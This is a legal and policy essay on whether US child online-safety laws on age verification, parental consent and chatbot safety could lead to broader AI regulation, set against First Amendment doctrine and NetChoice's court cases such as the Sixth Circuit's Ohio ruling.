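# Child-safety law as a route to general AI regulation, and its First Amendment limits

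## The question and the free-speech rules behind it

American states have passed many laws to protect children online, most of them in this decade. Some require social media companies to check users' ages or get a parent's consent. Others limit certain features for minors or make companies study the risks their products pose to children. As of October 2025, at least sixteen states had laws on minors' use of social media, according to *Content Neutrality for Kids*, a student note in the *Harvard Law Review*. Technology companies have challenged such laws under the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. By October 2025, they had won nearly all of these cases in the federal trial courts.

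Legislators have since turned to AI chatbots, largely because of the suicides of teenagers who had confided in them. In August 2026, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, from the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), reported nearly 100 state bills on chatbots. State attorneys general have also gone to court, and Calvert (2026) suggested in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* that Florida's suit against OpenAI may show lawmakers what to prohibit next. Some of the chatbot bills would require risk assessments before release, independent audits, and incident reports. These are also the main instruments in proposals to govern the most capable AI models, whoever uses them.

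The *wedge claim* is that rules adopted to protect children will lead to obligations covering adult users, general-purpose models or AI development as a whole. Some people who make the claim hope this will happen, and others warn against it.

### What the wedge claim can mean

The claim bundles together three predictions, and any of them could come true without the others.

One prediction is that rules for children will also affect adults. A company cannot treat minors differently until it knows which users are minors, so a duty owed to children tends to bring some form of age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age, from a ticked box to an identity document) for everybody. *Same old playbook, new target*, from the free-speech group FIRE, notes that New York's S 5668 would make every user, adults included, verify their age before chatting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF)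 described the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill, as an age-gating mandate that could apply to nearly every public chatbot. Good evidence for the prediction would be laws like these taking effect and surviving in court, or a company giving everyone the children's version because sorting users is too much trouble. Evidence against it would be laws that apply only where a company already knows a user is a minor, and products that treat minors and adults separately. ITIF favors a "child flag", with which a parent marks an account as a child's and other users go unchecked. OpenAI has said that it will detect users' ages automatically and adjust content to match, which adults may hardly notice if it works well.

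Another prediction is that child-safety laws will end up regulating general-purpose models. Legislators often have companion chatbots in mind, which California law defines as AI systems with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across interactions, but a loose definition covers much more. Andy Jun of the advocacy group TechFreedom said in Broadband Breakfast's *Inside the Race to Protect Children from AI* that the GUARD Act's definitions would cover ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Broad definitions give the prediction only limited support, because a developer can often comply by adding a filter or a teenagers' mode to its consumer app while selling the same underlying model to businesses unchanged. A child-safety law that forced a developer to test or retrain the model itself before release would be much stronger evidence. Definitions confined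 to companion apps, or exemptions for general assistants, would count against the prediction.

The remaining prediction is that legislators will copy risk assessments, audits and incident reports from child-safety law into general AI law. A resemblance between the laws proves little, since regulators in many fields use risk assessments and audits. Drafting history, such as shared text and sponsors, would be better evidence, as would an audit duty that a state first imposed to protect children and later extended to other risks. Child-safety bills that pass only after losing those duties would be evidence against the prediction. California's AB 1064 came close to this. Its original version would have required AI developers to have their products audited for safety, according to Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*. The legislature passed a weaker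 version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, saying it might amount to a ban on minors' use of the products.

Utah came closest to combining the two agendas in one bill. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), known as HB 286, would have required developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish public safety plans, child protection plans and summaries of risk assessments. AI experts and child-safety groups both helped draft it, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. In the floor debate, Fiefia, its Republican sponsor, said that a teenager named Adam had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. The White House had already sent a memo calling the bill "unfixable", and the Utah House set it aside without a final vote, Utah Public Radio (2026) reported. The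 drafters started with a frontier AI bill and added protections for children, which is the reverse of the wedge that bills like HB 286 are often taken to illustrate. The bill is good evidence that politicians find the combination attractive, but not that it can pass.

All three predictions leave out the possibility that narrow child-safety laws could satisfy the political demand for anything broader. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found strikingly similar chatbot bills in six states in 2026, modeled on an Oregon law but with new exemptions that would shield AI companies from liability in some circumstances. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance feared that legislators would pass the bills and "feel like they did their job".

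### Who hopes for it and who fears it

Leicht's *AI & Child Safety* makes the fullest case for using child safety as a way into wider regulation. Leicht argues that narrow fixes fail because children lie about their ages, borrow adult accounts or move to less careful services. Once a child-safety rule exists, a developer can say that its system worked and that the child, the parents or the school got around it. Leicht also thinks the deaths of teenagers raise the question of how very persuasive systems should behave toward people who come to depend on them, which has little to do with age. Leicht sees public attention to children as an unusually good opportunity to settle that question for everyone, perhaps through licensed private bodies that set and check standards.

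Advocates for children also see wider benefits in child-safety rules. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, the nonprofit that lobbied for the audit in AB 1064, compared the audit to crash-testing a car seat and told Transformer that such testing could also help with dangers like AI-assisted weapons development. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, pointed out that adults are also open to flattery and manipulation, so protections against these would benefit everyone. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was more guarded. Brundage would prefer federal transparency and audit requirements for frontier companies that also cover risks to children, and worried that separate laws for separate risks would leave gaps.

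People who fear this spread describe much the same mechanism but object to the result. Discourse Magazine called the warning labels in California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, a "Trojan horse" for government control of every generative AI system. The partisan newsletter Dossier went further in *The AI Safety Racket*, alleging that left-wing activists use children to smuggle AI regulation into Republican states. Dean Ball's *On AI and Children*, in Hyperdimensional, made the milder claim that some political actors are fighting a broader war against AI and see child safety as a useful "entry point". Ball nonetheless supports a simple law requiring large AI companies to offer age detection, content guardrails for minors and parental controls. ITIF's *AI and Kids Safety Need Separate Solutions Not New Problems* (2026) argued for keeping AI regulation and child safety entirely separate, and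 criticized a federal bill for combining AI governance with broad duties of care toward minors.

Much of this is guesswork about motives. Even if every accusation were true, that would not settle whether legislatures will pass the bills or whether courts will uphold them. There is far more evidence about the courts, most of it from a single trade group's litigation.

### NetChoice

NetChoice is a nonprofit trade association of internet companies based in Washington. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) against SB 976, a California law on personalized feeds, lists Google, Meta, Nextdoor, Pinterest and X among the members whose services the law would regulate. The Associated Press (2026) reports that TikTok and Snapchat are also members. NetChoice sues on its members' behalf and also asserts the speech rights of the people who use their services, so a teenager's right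 to read something can be at issue even though no teenager has sued.

An early NetChoice suit against Maine, over a law restricting how minors could use online services, ended in an injunction and then in the law's repeal in 2010 (NetChoice, *About Us*). By November 13, 2026, NetChoice's website listed 27 cases, including challenges to age checks and warning labels but also to rules on online marketplaces and content moderation. That day it sued New York over state-written warnings on social media (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). Later that month it also sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act and Vermont's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which is due to take effect at the start of 2027 (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*).

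None of the 27 case titles mentions chatbots. In March 2026, NetChoice (2026) testified against a Connecticut AI bill, SB 5, and recommended that the state pass only the bill's educational provisions. But NetChoice's court record is about social media, so anyone predicting how a chatbot law would fare has to reason by analogy from that record.

### How a court tests a speech law

A judge in one of these cases usually first decides whether the law is *content-based*, meaning that it applies because of the subject or message of speech. California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, which the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), was content-based because it depended on what a game showed.

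A content-based law normally has to pass *strict scrutiny*, which means it must serve a compelling interest by the least speech-restrictive means. The video-game ban failed that test, as do most laws subjected to it. A content-neutral law faces *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires it to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Court applied this test in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) to a federal requirement that cable systems carry local stations, because the requirement did not depend on what the stations broadcast.

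The line between the two kinds of law is unclear. *Content Neutrality for Kids* describes courts disagreeing over whether "social" in a social media law refers to a subject of speech or a form of it. Exemptions can also decide which kind a law is. A Georgia law failed to qualify as content-neutral because it exempted news and sports sites. A legislature that wants the milder test therefore has to choose a law's exemptions as carefully as its coverage.

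Some laws dictate words instead of restricting them. Lawyers call this *compelled speech*, and New York's warning labels are an example.

It also matters whether a lawsuit challenges a law on its face or as applied. A *facial challenge* asks a court to strike down a law or provision across its applications. The video-game industry brought one against California before the state had enforced its ban. An *as-applied challenge* asks a court to bar enforcement only against particular parties or uses. The maker of a homework-help chatbot might bring one if a state tried to enforce a companion-chatbot law against it. Facial challenges have become harder to win since *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider a law's full range of applications. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, distinguished the two questions when it ruled for Ohio's parental-consent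 law in June 2026. JURIST's *US federal appeals court restores Ohio social media restrictions for minors* quotes the court's statement that NetChoice had not shown a violation of its members' rights, "let alone" that the law was invalid on its face.

Many of the industry's victories are *preliminary injunctions*, early orders that block enforcement while a case proceeds. For example, a federal court in Arkansas issued one against that state's Act 900, a social media law, in a case listed in NetChoice's *Litigation Center*. A judge who grants a preliminary injunction predicts that the challenger will probably win, and that prediction can be wrong. All five injunctions against other states' laws that NetChoice cited in its 2024 complaint were preliminary at the time. One blocked the Ohio law that the Sixth Circuit later upheld, though that court put its ruling on hold so that NetChoice could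 ask for Supreme Court review.

### From a lunch counter to the internet

The Supreme Court has considered efforts to protect children from speech many times, and courts rely mainly on five of those decisions in current cases.

*Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) is the precedent that states like best. Sam Ginsberg, who ran a store on Long Island, sold two "girlie" magazines to a sixteen-year-old boy. The magazines were not obscene for adults, but New York made it a crime to sell minors sexual material that was harmful to them, even if adults had a right to buy it. The Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that obscenity lies outside the First Amendment and that a state could adjust its definition of obscenity to the age of the buyer. New York did not need to prove that the magazines did any damage. It was enough that the legislature's belief in their harmfulness "was not irrational". That standard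 is far easier to meet than either kind of scrutiny, but the decision concerned only sexual material.

The limit became clear in *Erznoznik v. Jacksonville* (1975). The Florida city had prosecuted a drive-in theater manager under an ordinance that banned drive-ins from showing films containing nudity if the screen was visible from a public street. The city argued, among other things, that the ordinance protected children. The Court struck it down on its face because it covered all nudity, even a baby's buttocks, and not all nudity is obscene even for minors. The Court added that minors have significant First Amendment protection, and that government may not suppress speech just because a legislature thinks its ideas or images are unsuitable for them.

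*Reno v. ACLU* (1997) raised the question for the internet. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send "indecent" messages to anyone under eighteen over the internet, or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. Most speakers then had no affordable way to tell a child from an adult, so the safe course was to say nothing that a child should not read. The Court held that the law suppressed a large amount of speech that adults had a right to exchange. It removed the word "indecent" from one provision but left that provision's ban on obscene messages in force. Removing an invalid part of a law and keeping the rest is called *severance*.

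Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act. It covered only material harmful to minors on commercial websites, and it gave a defense to any site that checked ages, such as by asking for a credit card. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Court voted five to four to leave a preliminary injunction against the law in place. It reasoned that parents could install filtering software, which would restrict less speech and might work better because it could also block foreign sites beyond the reach of American law. The government had to show that filters would be less effective, and it had not yet done so.

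*Brown*, decided seven years later, concerned a California law that fined anyone who sold or rented certain violent video games to a minor up to $1,000 per violation. The law copied much of its wording from the test for obscenity. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion for the Court declined to extend *Ginsberg* to violence, because the obscenity exception covers sexual conduct and there was no American tradition of keeping violent stories, such as "Hansel and Gretel," from children. California objected that games are interactive. The Court answered that choose-your-own-adventure books had been interactive since at least 1969. Lawyers for chatbot companies are likely to find that answer useful.

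NetChoice set out the two rules behind these cases at the start of its complaint against SB 976. First, minors have speech rights of their own. A state may protect them from harm, but the Supreme Court said in *Brown* that it has no "free-floating power" over the ideas they encounter. Second, government may not protect minors by limiting adults to what is fit for a child. The Court applied this rule in *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), when it reversed a conviction under a law that kept books from all readers because they might corrupt the young.

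Together the rules leave a legislature little room. A law that restricts a chatbot's conversation for everyone runs into the rule about adults, while one that restricts only minors still needs a justification that respects their own rights. Age checks once looked like a way out, but they also looked like a burden on adults. The Supreme Court eased that difficulty for pornography sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), when it upheld a Texas age-check law under intermediate scrutiny. A year later, Mike Masnick argued on the technology blog Techdirt that the approval was already spreading to sites with no sexual content. If so, child-safety law is expanding what First Amendment doctrine allows governments to regulate, whatever happens in the legislatures.

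### What Brown required a state to prove

*Brown* also determined how strong a state's evidence must be. The Court held that under strict scrutiny a state must identify an "actual problem", and restricting speech must be actually necessary to solve it. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It relied instead on *Turner*, where the Court had let Congress act on a reasonable prediction from conflicting evidence. But *Turner* concerned a content-neutral law. Because California's law was content-based, the state bore the risk of uncertainty, and "ambiguous proof" was not enough.

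California's evidence came mainly from the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few colleagues. The Court found that their studies showed at best a correlation between violent entertainment and tiny effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after a violent game. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had also conceded that the effects he reported were about the same size as those of television violence, and that studies had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and a picture of a gun. California restricted none of those things. It also let any child have the games if a parent, or even an aunt or uncle, approved. The Court took this as a sign that the state was not addressing a serious problem, and said that such gaps alone were enough to defeat the law.

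California also could not justify the law as a way to help parents. The industry already rated its games, and the Federal Trade Commission had found that it was better than the film and music industries at keeping adult-rated products from children. About 20 percent of minors could still buy the games, but the Court saw no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of further progress.

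A state defending a restriction on what chatbots say to minors would start with graver allegations than California had, since they involve suicide and California's evidence involved effects such as children making louder noises after playing a violent game. The state would still need to show that chatbots caused the harm, that the harm differs from any caused by books, television or search engines, and that parental controls would not be adequate. If it instead regulated a feature regardless of what the chatbot said, and a court accepted the law as content-neutral, the legislature could act on a reasonable prediction while the science was still disputed.

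Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed in *Brown* that the law should be struck down, but only because its terms were too imprecise. Alito thought the majority was too quick to treat a new technology like an old one. He would have given more weight to the judgment of legislators, who "may be in a better position" to assess the technology's effects.

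## Age checks and parental consent

Many states have tried to protect children by controlling who may open a social media account. These access laws are the main test of the prediction that rules for children will extend to adults. They are also the laws that states have recently begun to defend successfully in court.

### How an access law works

Ohio's Parental Notification by Social Media Operators Act became law in July 2023. According to the Sixth Circuit's ruling in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (Judges Clay, Batchelder and Ritz, 2026), the Act applies to websites and apps that let users interact socially with each other, build a profile, keep a list of contacts and post content that others can see. The service must also target children under 16 or be one that they can reasonably be expected to use. The Act exempts search engines, cloud storage, product reviews and the comment sections of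 established news outlets. Most chatbots fall outside this definition because they talk to one person at a time and don't let users interact with each other, though a companion app with a public feed might be covered.

The company then has to establish each user's age. It can ask for a birth date, estimate age from the user's face or behavior, check an identity document, or rely on a signal from the user's phone. Georgia's and Mississippi's laws require commercially reasonable efforts to verify age, which leaves the method largely to the company. Ohio's Act does not mention age verification, though it sets detailed rules for parental consent.

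A child under 16 who wants an account in Ohio needs a parent's or guardian's consent to the contract, including the terms of service. The company must collect that consent by one of five methods, such as a signed form, a credit card or a call to a toll-free number with trained staff. It must also show the parent what tools it offers for moderating content, and confirm the consent by mail or telephone. Without consent, the company must deny the child access. A parent can later withdraw consent. Florida's HB 3 is stricter with younger children, barring those under 14 from platforms with addictive features even with parental consent. It requires consent for 14- and 15-year-olds.

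Ohio's attorney general enforces the Act and can subpoena documents and witnesses. A court can fine a company up to $1,000 a day for the first 60 days of noncompliance, up to $5,000 a day for the next 30 and up to $10,000 a day after that. Fines for a full year would total at most about $3 million, which is trivial for Meta but could ruin a small site.

Any duty that depends on age requires companies to check adults as well as children. If a law makes the company responsible for every child who gets through, adults who have no identification or will not hand it over lose access along with the children. Parents who give consent also have to identify themselves. FIRE's case page for *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* and Reason's *6th Circuit backs ban on Ohio minors using social media* (2026) both describe Ohio's Act as requiring all users to verify their age.

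Ohio denies this. Its lawyer told the trial court that the Act was "a self-reporting statute", under which a company need not investigate a child who lies about being over 16. On that reading, an adult in Ohio would only have to enter a birth date. A cautious company might not rely on that reading, since the text doesn't address the question and a later attorney general could interpret it differently. Similar laws can therefore burden adults very differently, depending on whether a company may accept the ages its users report.

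### The pornography precedent

States have become more confident about age checks largely because of *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2025. The case concerned Texas's HB 1181, which applies to commercial websites if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. These sites must verify that each visitor is at least 18, using identification or transactional data such as employment records, or face penalties of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors get in. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. The Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce it under rational-basis review, which requires only that a law be a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim.

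The Supreme Court ruled six to three for Texas but applied intermediate scrutiny, a test between those two. Justice Clarence Thomas began from *Ginsberg*, under which minors have no right to material that is obscene for them. If a state may keep such material from minors, he reasoned, it may also use the ordinary means of doing so, which is to require proof of age, as with alcohol and tobacco. Adults have a right to the material, but Thomas concluded that they have no right to get it without showing their age. The burden on them was therefore incidental to a restriction on speech that the Constitution does not protect for minors, and intermediate scrutiny was enough. He thought that strict scrutiny would endanger even the long-accepted age checks in shops, and that rational-basis review would not account for the burden on adults.

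*Reno* and *Ashcroft* were obstacles to this conclusion because the Court had applied strict scrutiny to the internet laws in both cases. Thomas read those laws as outright bans, under which checking ages was at most a defense to prosecution.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought those precedents required strict scrutiny, because HB 1181 singles out speech by its content and burdens adults' access to it. Kagan left open that Texas could still win by showing that no other measure would protect children as well while interfering less with adults. Kagan also rejected the comparison with showing ID in a shop, because a clerk glances at a driver's license and hands it back, while a website may keep a record linking a named person to what they watched.

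Lawyers now disagree about whether the ruling applies only to sexual material. Its reasoning suggests that it does, because Thomas's argument depends on minors having no right to the speech in question, and under *Brown* they have a right to nearly all other speech. An age check for social media therefore enforces a restriction that the state must also justify, whereas states may already keep minors from pornography. Lawyers who read *Paxton* more broadly think it shows that proving one's age is a familiar and modest burden in any setting. Masnick's warning that the approval was spreading reflects how much that reading appeals to states.

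None of the three judges in *Yost* used *Paxton* to lower the level of scrutiny. But a state can also reach intermediate scrutiny by persuading a court that its law is content-neutral, an argument that does not depend on *Paxton*'s treatment of pornography. *Paxton* would closely fit an age check on a chatbot designed for sexual conversation, but a state would need the content-neutrality argument to get intermediate scrutiny for an age check on a general assistant.

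### Ohio's law in the Sixth Circuit

NetChoice sued Ohio on January 5, 2024, ten days before the Act was due to take effect. Judge Algenon Marbley, of the federal trial court, temporarily blocked the Act, then in April 2025 declared it unconstitutional and blocked it permanently. The Sixth Circuit was therefore reviewing a final judgment, unlike the courts in most of the cases about other states' laws. On June 18, 2026, it reversed 2–1 and ordered judgment for Ohio. Judge Eric Clay wrote the lead opinion, Judge Alice Batchelder agreed with the result for different reasons, and Judge Kevin Ritz dissented.

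The panel first had to decide whose rights were at issue. A party can normally assert only its own rights, but courts make exceptions when it has a close relationship with someone else whose rights are affected, and they do so generously in free-speech cases. Clay declined to make an exception for NetChoice because its members profit from the attention of the minors it claimed to speak for. One study in the record estimated that six large platforms had earned about $11 billion in a year from advertising to Americans under 18. Clay reasoned that a well-informed child might welcome the Act's protection, while NetChoice would presumably support the broadest possible speech right even if that left minors worse off. Batchelder called the interests of NetChoice's members and minors "opposed to one another" and noted that minors in Texas had managed to sue over a similar law themselves.

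Ritz answered that the interests need to match only on the right at stake, access to the platforms. Ritz relied on *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let a beer vendor assert the rights of young male customers. The vendor wanted to sell them beer that could hurt them, but was still a good advocate for their right to buy it. The precedent is awkward for the other two judges. Clay's best reply was that a social media company tries to hold a child's attention for years, whereas a beer vendor's dealings with a customer end with the sale.

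On the merits, Clay found the Act content-based for two reasons. Its list of factors for deciding whether children are likely to use a site includes subject matter, music and the presence of child celebrities, and its exemption for comments on news favors one topic over others. Clay therefore applied strict scrutiny, which content-based laws rarely survive, but held that the Act did.

*Brown* was the main obstacle, since California's video-game law had also let parents decide. Clay distinguished it on several grounds. California had restricted particular content, while Ohio was trying to reduce the effects of using social media at all. Ohio's evidence, including a warning from the Surgeon General, linked social media to depression and distorted body image, which are more serious than the effects California had shown. And Ohio wanted parents involved because their involvement would make social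 media less harmful, whatever they thought of the content. Clay did not think publicizing existing parental controls better would work as well, because children can get online in many ways and parents cannot keep up with every new platform. Clay considered the consent requirement only a "marginal burden" and also accepted Ohio's argument that the Act applies only when a company makes a contract with a child, so a company could avoid penalties by dropping its contract requirement.

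Ritz thought the Act protected children too little and covered too many sites. He doubted that consent would prevent lost sleep or addiction, since a child can scroll all night without supervision once a parent has consented. A company also cannot know whether the adult on the toll-free line is the child's parent. Yet the Act covers sites such as Goodreads, where readers discuss books, along with Instagram and TikTok. If Ohio objected to particular contract terms, it could have banned those terms. Ritz also noticed a tension in the lead opinion, which found the Act content-based but distinguished *Brown* on the ground that the Act did not concern subject matter.

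Batchelder did not reach these arguments, because NetChoice had not identified and weighed the Act's full range of applications, as *Moody* requires. The Act covers both curated feeds, which may be the platform's own expression, and private messages, which may not be. The trial judge had asked the parties whether they wanted to add to the record in light of *Moody*. NetChoice had said the record was sufficient, and Batchelder held it to that answer.

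The judges' votes on each question were as follows.

| Question | Clay | Batchelder | Ritz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can NetChoice assert minors' rights? | No | No | Yes |
| Does strict scrutiny apply? | Yes | Doubtful, but undecided | Yes |
| Does the Act survive strict scrutiny? | Yes | Undecided | No |
| Does the facial free-speech challenge succeed? | No | No | Yes |
| Is the Act too vague on its face? | No | No | Undecided |

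Clay and Batchelder agreed that NetChoice could not speak for minors and that its two facial challenges failed, but their reasoning differed. On standing, for example, Clay weighed several factors, while Batchelder asked whether NetChoice had a close relationship with the minors. Clay and Ritz agreed on strict scrutiny, but later courts do not usually treat a point as binding if it needs a dissenter's vote for a majority. Only one judge concluded that parental consent can satisfy strict scrutiny.

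The ruling is therefore narrower than Ohio's account of it. In the Ohio Attorney General's *Statement From AG Wilson on Ruling in Social Media Parental-Consent Case* (2026), Andy Wilson said the court had agreed that parents should have a say in what children see online. Only Clay endorsed the consent requirement on its merits, partly because the requirement does not control what children see.

The standing ruling could matter more than the lead opinion's treatment of *Brown*. Batchelder pointed out that minors' right to use a site may raise the same question for every site, while a company's own speech rights vary from one feature to the next. A trade group that can assert only its members' rights will therefore find a facial challenge harder to prove. Being unable to assert users' rights could hurt an AI developer more, because courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is the developer's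 speech. If it is not, the developer's best argument may be the user's right to receive information. But Clay described the conflict between NetChoice and its young users as unique, and did not expect the same result where a platform's interests and its users' are better aligned.

### The criticism and the appeal

In *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, Calvert (2026) argues that Clay was far too lenient with Ohio. *Brown* faulted California for not proving a direct causal link, while Clay accepted a "potentially significant connection". Calvert also thinks Clay gave little attention to the tools parents already have, and calls the standing ruling an outlier because many other courts have let NetChoice assert users' rights.

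The criticism of the evidence is largely right. Batchelder described the record in more detail than Clay and found it mixed. The stronger evidence included a study of Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges, which gave researchers something close to an experiment. Facebook's arrival was associated with a 9 percent rise in depression and a 12 percent rise in anxiety. But Ohio's Act does not cover college students, and the Surgeon General conceded that most of the research was correlational and concerned adults or young adults. Batchelder partly blamed the companies for the gaps because they had not given researchers enough data. The parties had also agreed to skip discovery and use no expert witnesses. A full trial could produce better evidence for either side, so *Yost* is a weak basis for predicting how a court would judge a better-documented law.

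NetChoice's *Motion to Stay Issuance of Mandate* (2026) adds an argument from *Paxton*, where Thomas wrote that strict scrutiny is "fatal in fact absent truly extraordinary circumstances". An ordinary consent requirement covering thousands of sites is hard to describe as extraordinary. That argument does not weaken Batchelder's opinion, though, and NetChoice needs to overcome both to win.

In July 2026, NetChoice asked the Sixth Circuit to reconsider a decision it called "egregiously wrong", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Seeks New Hearing On Ohio Social Media Law* (2026). The court refused on August 5. Twelve days later, the Sixth Circuit's order in *NetChoice, LLC v. David Anthony Yost* (2026) delayed the ruling's effect so that NetChoice could petition the Supreme Court. If NetChoice files in time, Marbley's injunction stays in place until the Supreme Court disposes of the case. On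 October 23, MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reported a filing that previewed the upcoming petition. The usual deadline, ninety days after a rehearing is refused, fell in early November, but a Justice can extend it by up to sixty days.

### Mississippi, Florida and the trial courts

Mississippi's HB 1126 requires social media companies to make commercially reasonable efforts to verify users' ages and to get a parent's consent before a minor opens an account. A trial judge barred the state from enforcing it against several NetChoice members, but in July 2025 the Fifth Circuit lifted the injunction while it considered the appeal. NetChoice asked the Supreme Court to restore the injunction, and in August 2025 the Court refused without giving reasons (*NetChoice v. Fitch*).

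Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was "likely unconstitutional" under the Court's precedents, but he agreed with the refusal because NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favored it at that stage. The order let Mississippi keep enforcing the law. It does not commit any other Justice to either of Kavanaugh's views. The Fifth Circuit heard argument in February 2026 and had not ruled when NetChoice filed its Ohio motion that August.

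Mississippi's experience bears on the wedge claim. NetChoice told the Sixth Circuit that in the few states where such laws had taken effect, several members had barred some or all users. When a site blocks a whole state because it cannot afford to check users' ages, a children's law cuts off every adult there too. NetChoice is a party to the litigation, but blocking a state is public, so a false claim about it would be easy to disprove.

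Florida has won more clearly. A trial judge enjoined HB 3's social media provisions in June 2025, but the Eleventh Circuit let the state enforce them that November while the appeal continued. On October 14, 2026, the court threw out the injunction and found the law likely constitutional (Rohrer, 2026, *A federal appeals court upholds Florida's social media law*). The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that HB 3 does not regulate the content platforms host. MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026) quotes the court as saying that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected".

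Florida's drafting probably helped. HB 3 identifies platforms by features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay, and by how much time young people spend on them. It has no equivalent of Ohio's list of child-friendly subjects, music and celebrities, which gave Clay and Ritz a reason to call Ohio's Act content-based. A legislature writing an access law for chatbots would do better to follow Florida and define them by how they work rather than by the topics they discuss. The definition could depend, for instance, on whether a chatbot remembers a user or starts conversations unprompted.

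The day after the Florida ruling, the Eleventh Circuit also lifted the injunction against Georgia's law, which requires age checks and parental consent for users under 16. Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law* reported that NetChoice had not shown it was likely to win. The Georgia trial judge had sided with NetChoice, finding the law content-based because of its exemptions. Both October rulings concern preliminary injunctions, so NetChoice can still try to win the cases themselves.

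Trial courts elsewhere have mostly ruled the other way. In March 2025, an Arkansas court struck down the state's Act 689, which required age verification and parental consent. The judge objected that Arkansas had put barriers around entire platforms instead of "around the content or functions that raise concern". A Louisiana court blocked a similar law that December, and a Nebraska court did the same on June 27, 2026, nine days after *Yost*. NetChoice's August motion listed these three rulings with others from Georgia, Utah and Virginia, whose law sets a daily time limit. All six rulings were then on appeal, and the Georgia injunction is no longer in effect.

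The appeals courts now disagree about standing. In April 2025, the Fifth Circuit held in the Mississippi case that NetChoice could assert the rights of its members' users, while the Sixth Circuit held in *Yost* that it could not assert the rights of minors. The Supreme Court often takes cases to resolve such conflicts. The appeals courts disagree less directly about scrutiny. Two judges of the Sixth Circuit found Ohio's law content-based and the Eleventh Circuit found Florida's content-neutral, but the laws differ enough that both findings could be right.

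The Sixth and Eleventh Circuits have both sided with the state on the question that matters most to legislatures, whether a state may require parental consent at all. In August, appeals over similar laws were also pending in the Fourth, Fifth, Eighth and Tenth Circuits. A ruling on the merits against the state in any of those appeals would make Supreme Court review much more likely.

### Age signals from app stores and phones

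Some legislators want app stores, rather than individual services, to check users' ages. Texas's SB 2420, signed in May 2025, would require Apple and Google to verify the age of everyone who opens an app store account and place each person in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. They would link a minor's account to a parent's, and the parent would have to approve every download and purchase. The store would then pass the user's age bracket and the parent's decision to the app's developer, who would have to give the app an age rating and enforce any age limits. Utah passed a similar law in March 2025.

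The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that includes Apple and Google, sued Texas. Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, a student group, sued separately, joined by two minors. A suit by minors avoids the standing problem in *Yost* because minors can assert their own rights. On December 23, 2025, nine days before the law was to take effect, Judge Robert Pitman issued preliminary injunctions in both cases. He applied strict scrutiny and compared the law to one requiring bookstores to check every customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before a minor could enter and again before the minor could buy a book. Texas appealed to the Fifth Circuit.

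The law's main weakness, as Pitman's comparison shows, is that it covers nearly every app. A parent would have to approve a dictionary or newspaper app just like a social network. Ohio could at least argue that it had singled out services linked to particular harms.

California's AB 1043, signed in October 2025 and due to take effect at the start of 2027, requires much less. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system must request the user's age or birth date, which a parent enters if the user is a child. The system then makes the user's age bracket available to apps, and developers must request it when a user downloads and opens an app. The law doesn't require identification or parental approval for downloads. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one.

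AB 1043 would be harder to challenge than SB 2420 because it does not stop anyone from using an app and requires adults only to enter a date once. It is also easier to evade, since a parent can enter a false age and children often borrow devices.

Many child-safety duties, including some in California's companion-chatbot law, apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, so a company can limit its obligations by not finding out. AB 1043 matters for AI because the law treats a developer that receives an age signal as knowing the user's age bracket. General assistants such as ChatGPT will receive the signal, as companion apps will, although chatbots were not the law's main target.

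An age signal sent to every app also makes the next law easier to pass and defend. A legislature restricting how chatbots talk to users under 16 would not need to create an age-check system or persuade adults to accept one. It could attach the new duty to the existing signal. In court, the state could argue that the duty places no further burden on adults, which would weaken the objection that defeated the Communications Decency Act in *Reno*. The state would still have to justify whatever it restricted for minors.

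The signal is much less useful for regulating AI models themselves. It gives an app the age bracket of the phone's user, and the developer can respond with a teenagers' mode. It may not reach a chatbot opened in a web browser. The signal also gives companies a new argument against less targeted laws. Under the reasoning of *Ashcroft*, a state that bars minors from a chatbot altogether may have to explain why an age bracket set by a parent, with matching controls, would not have been enough.

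## Required risk reports and warning labels

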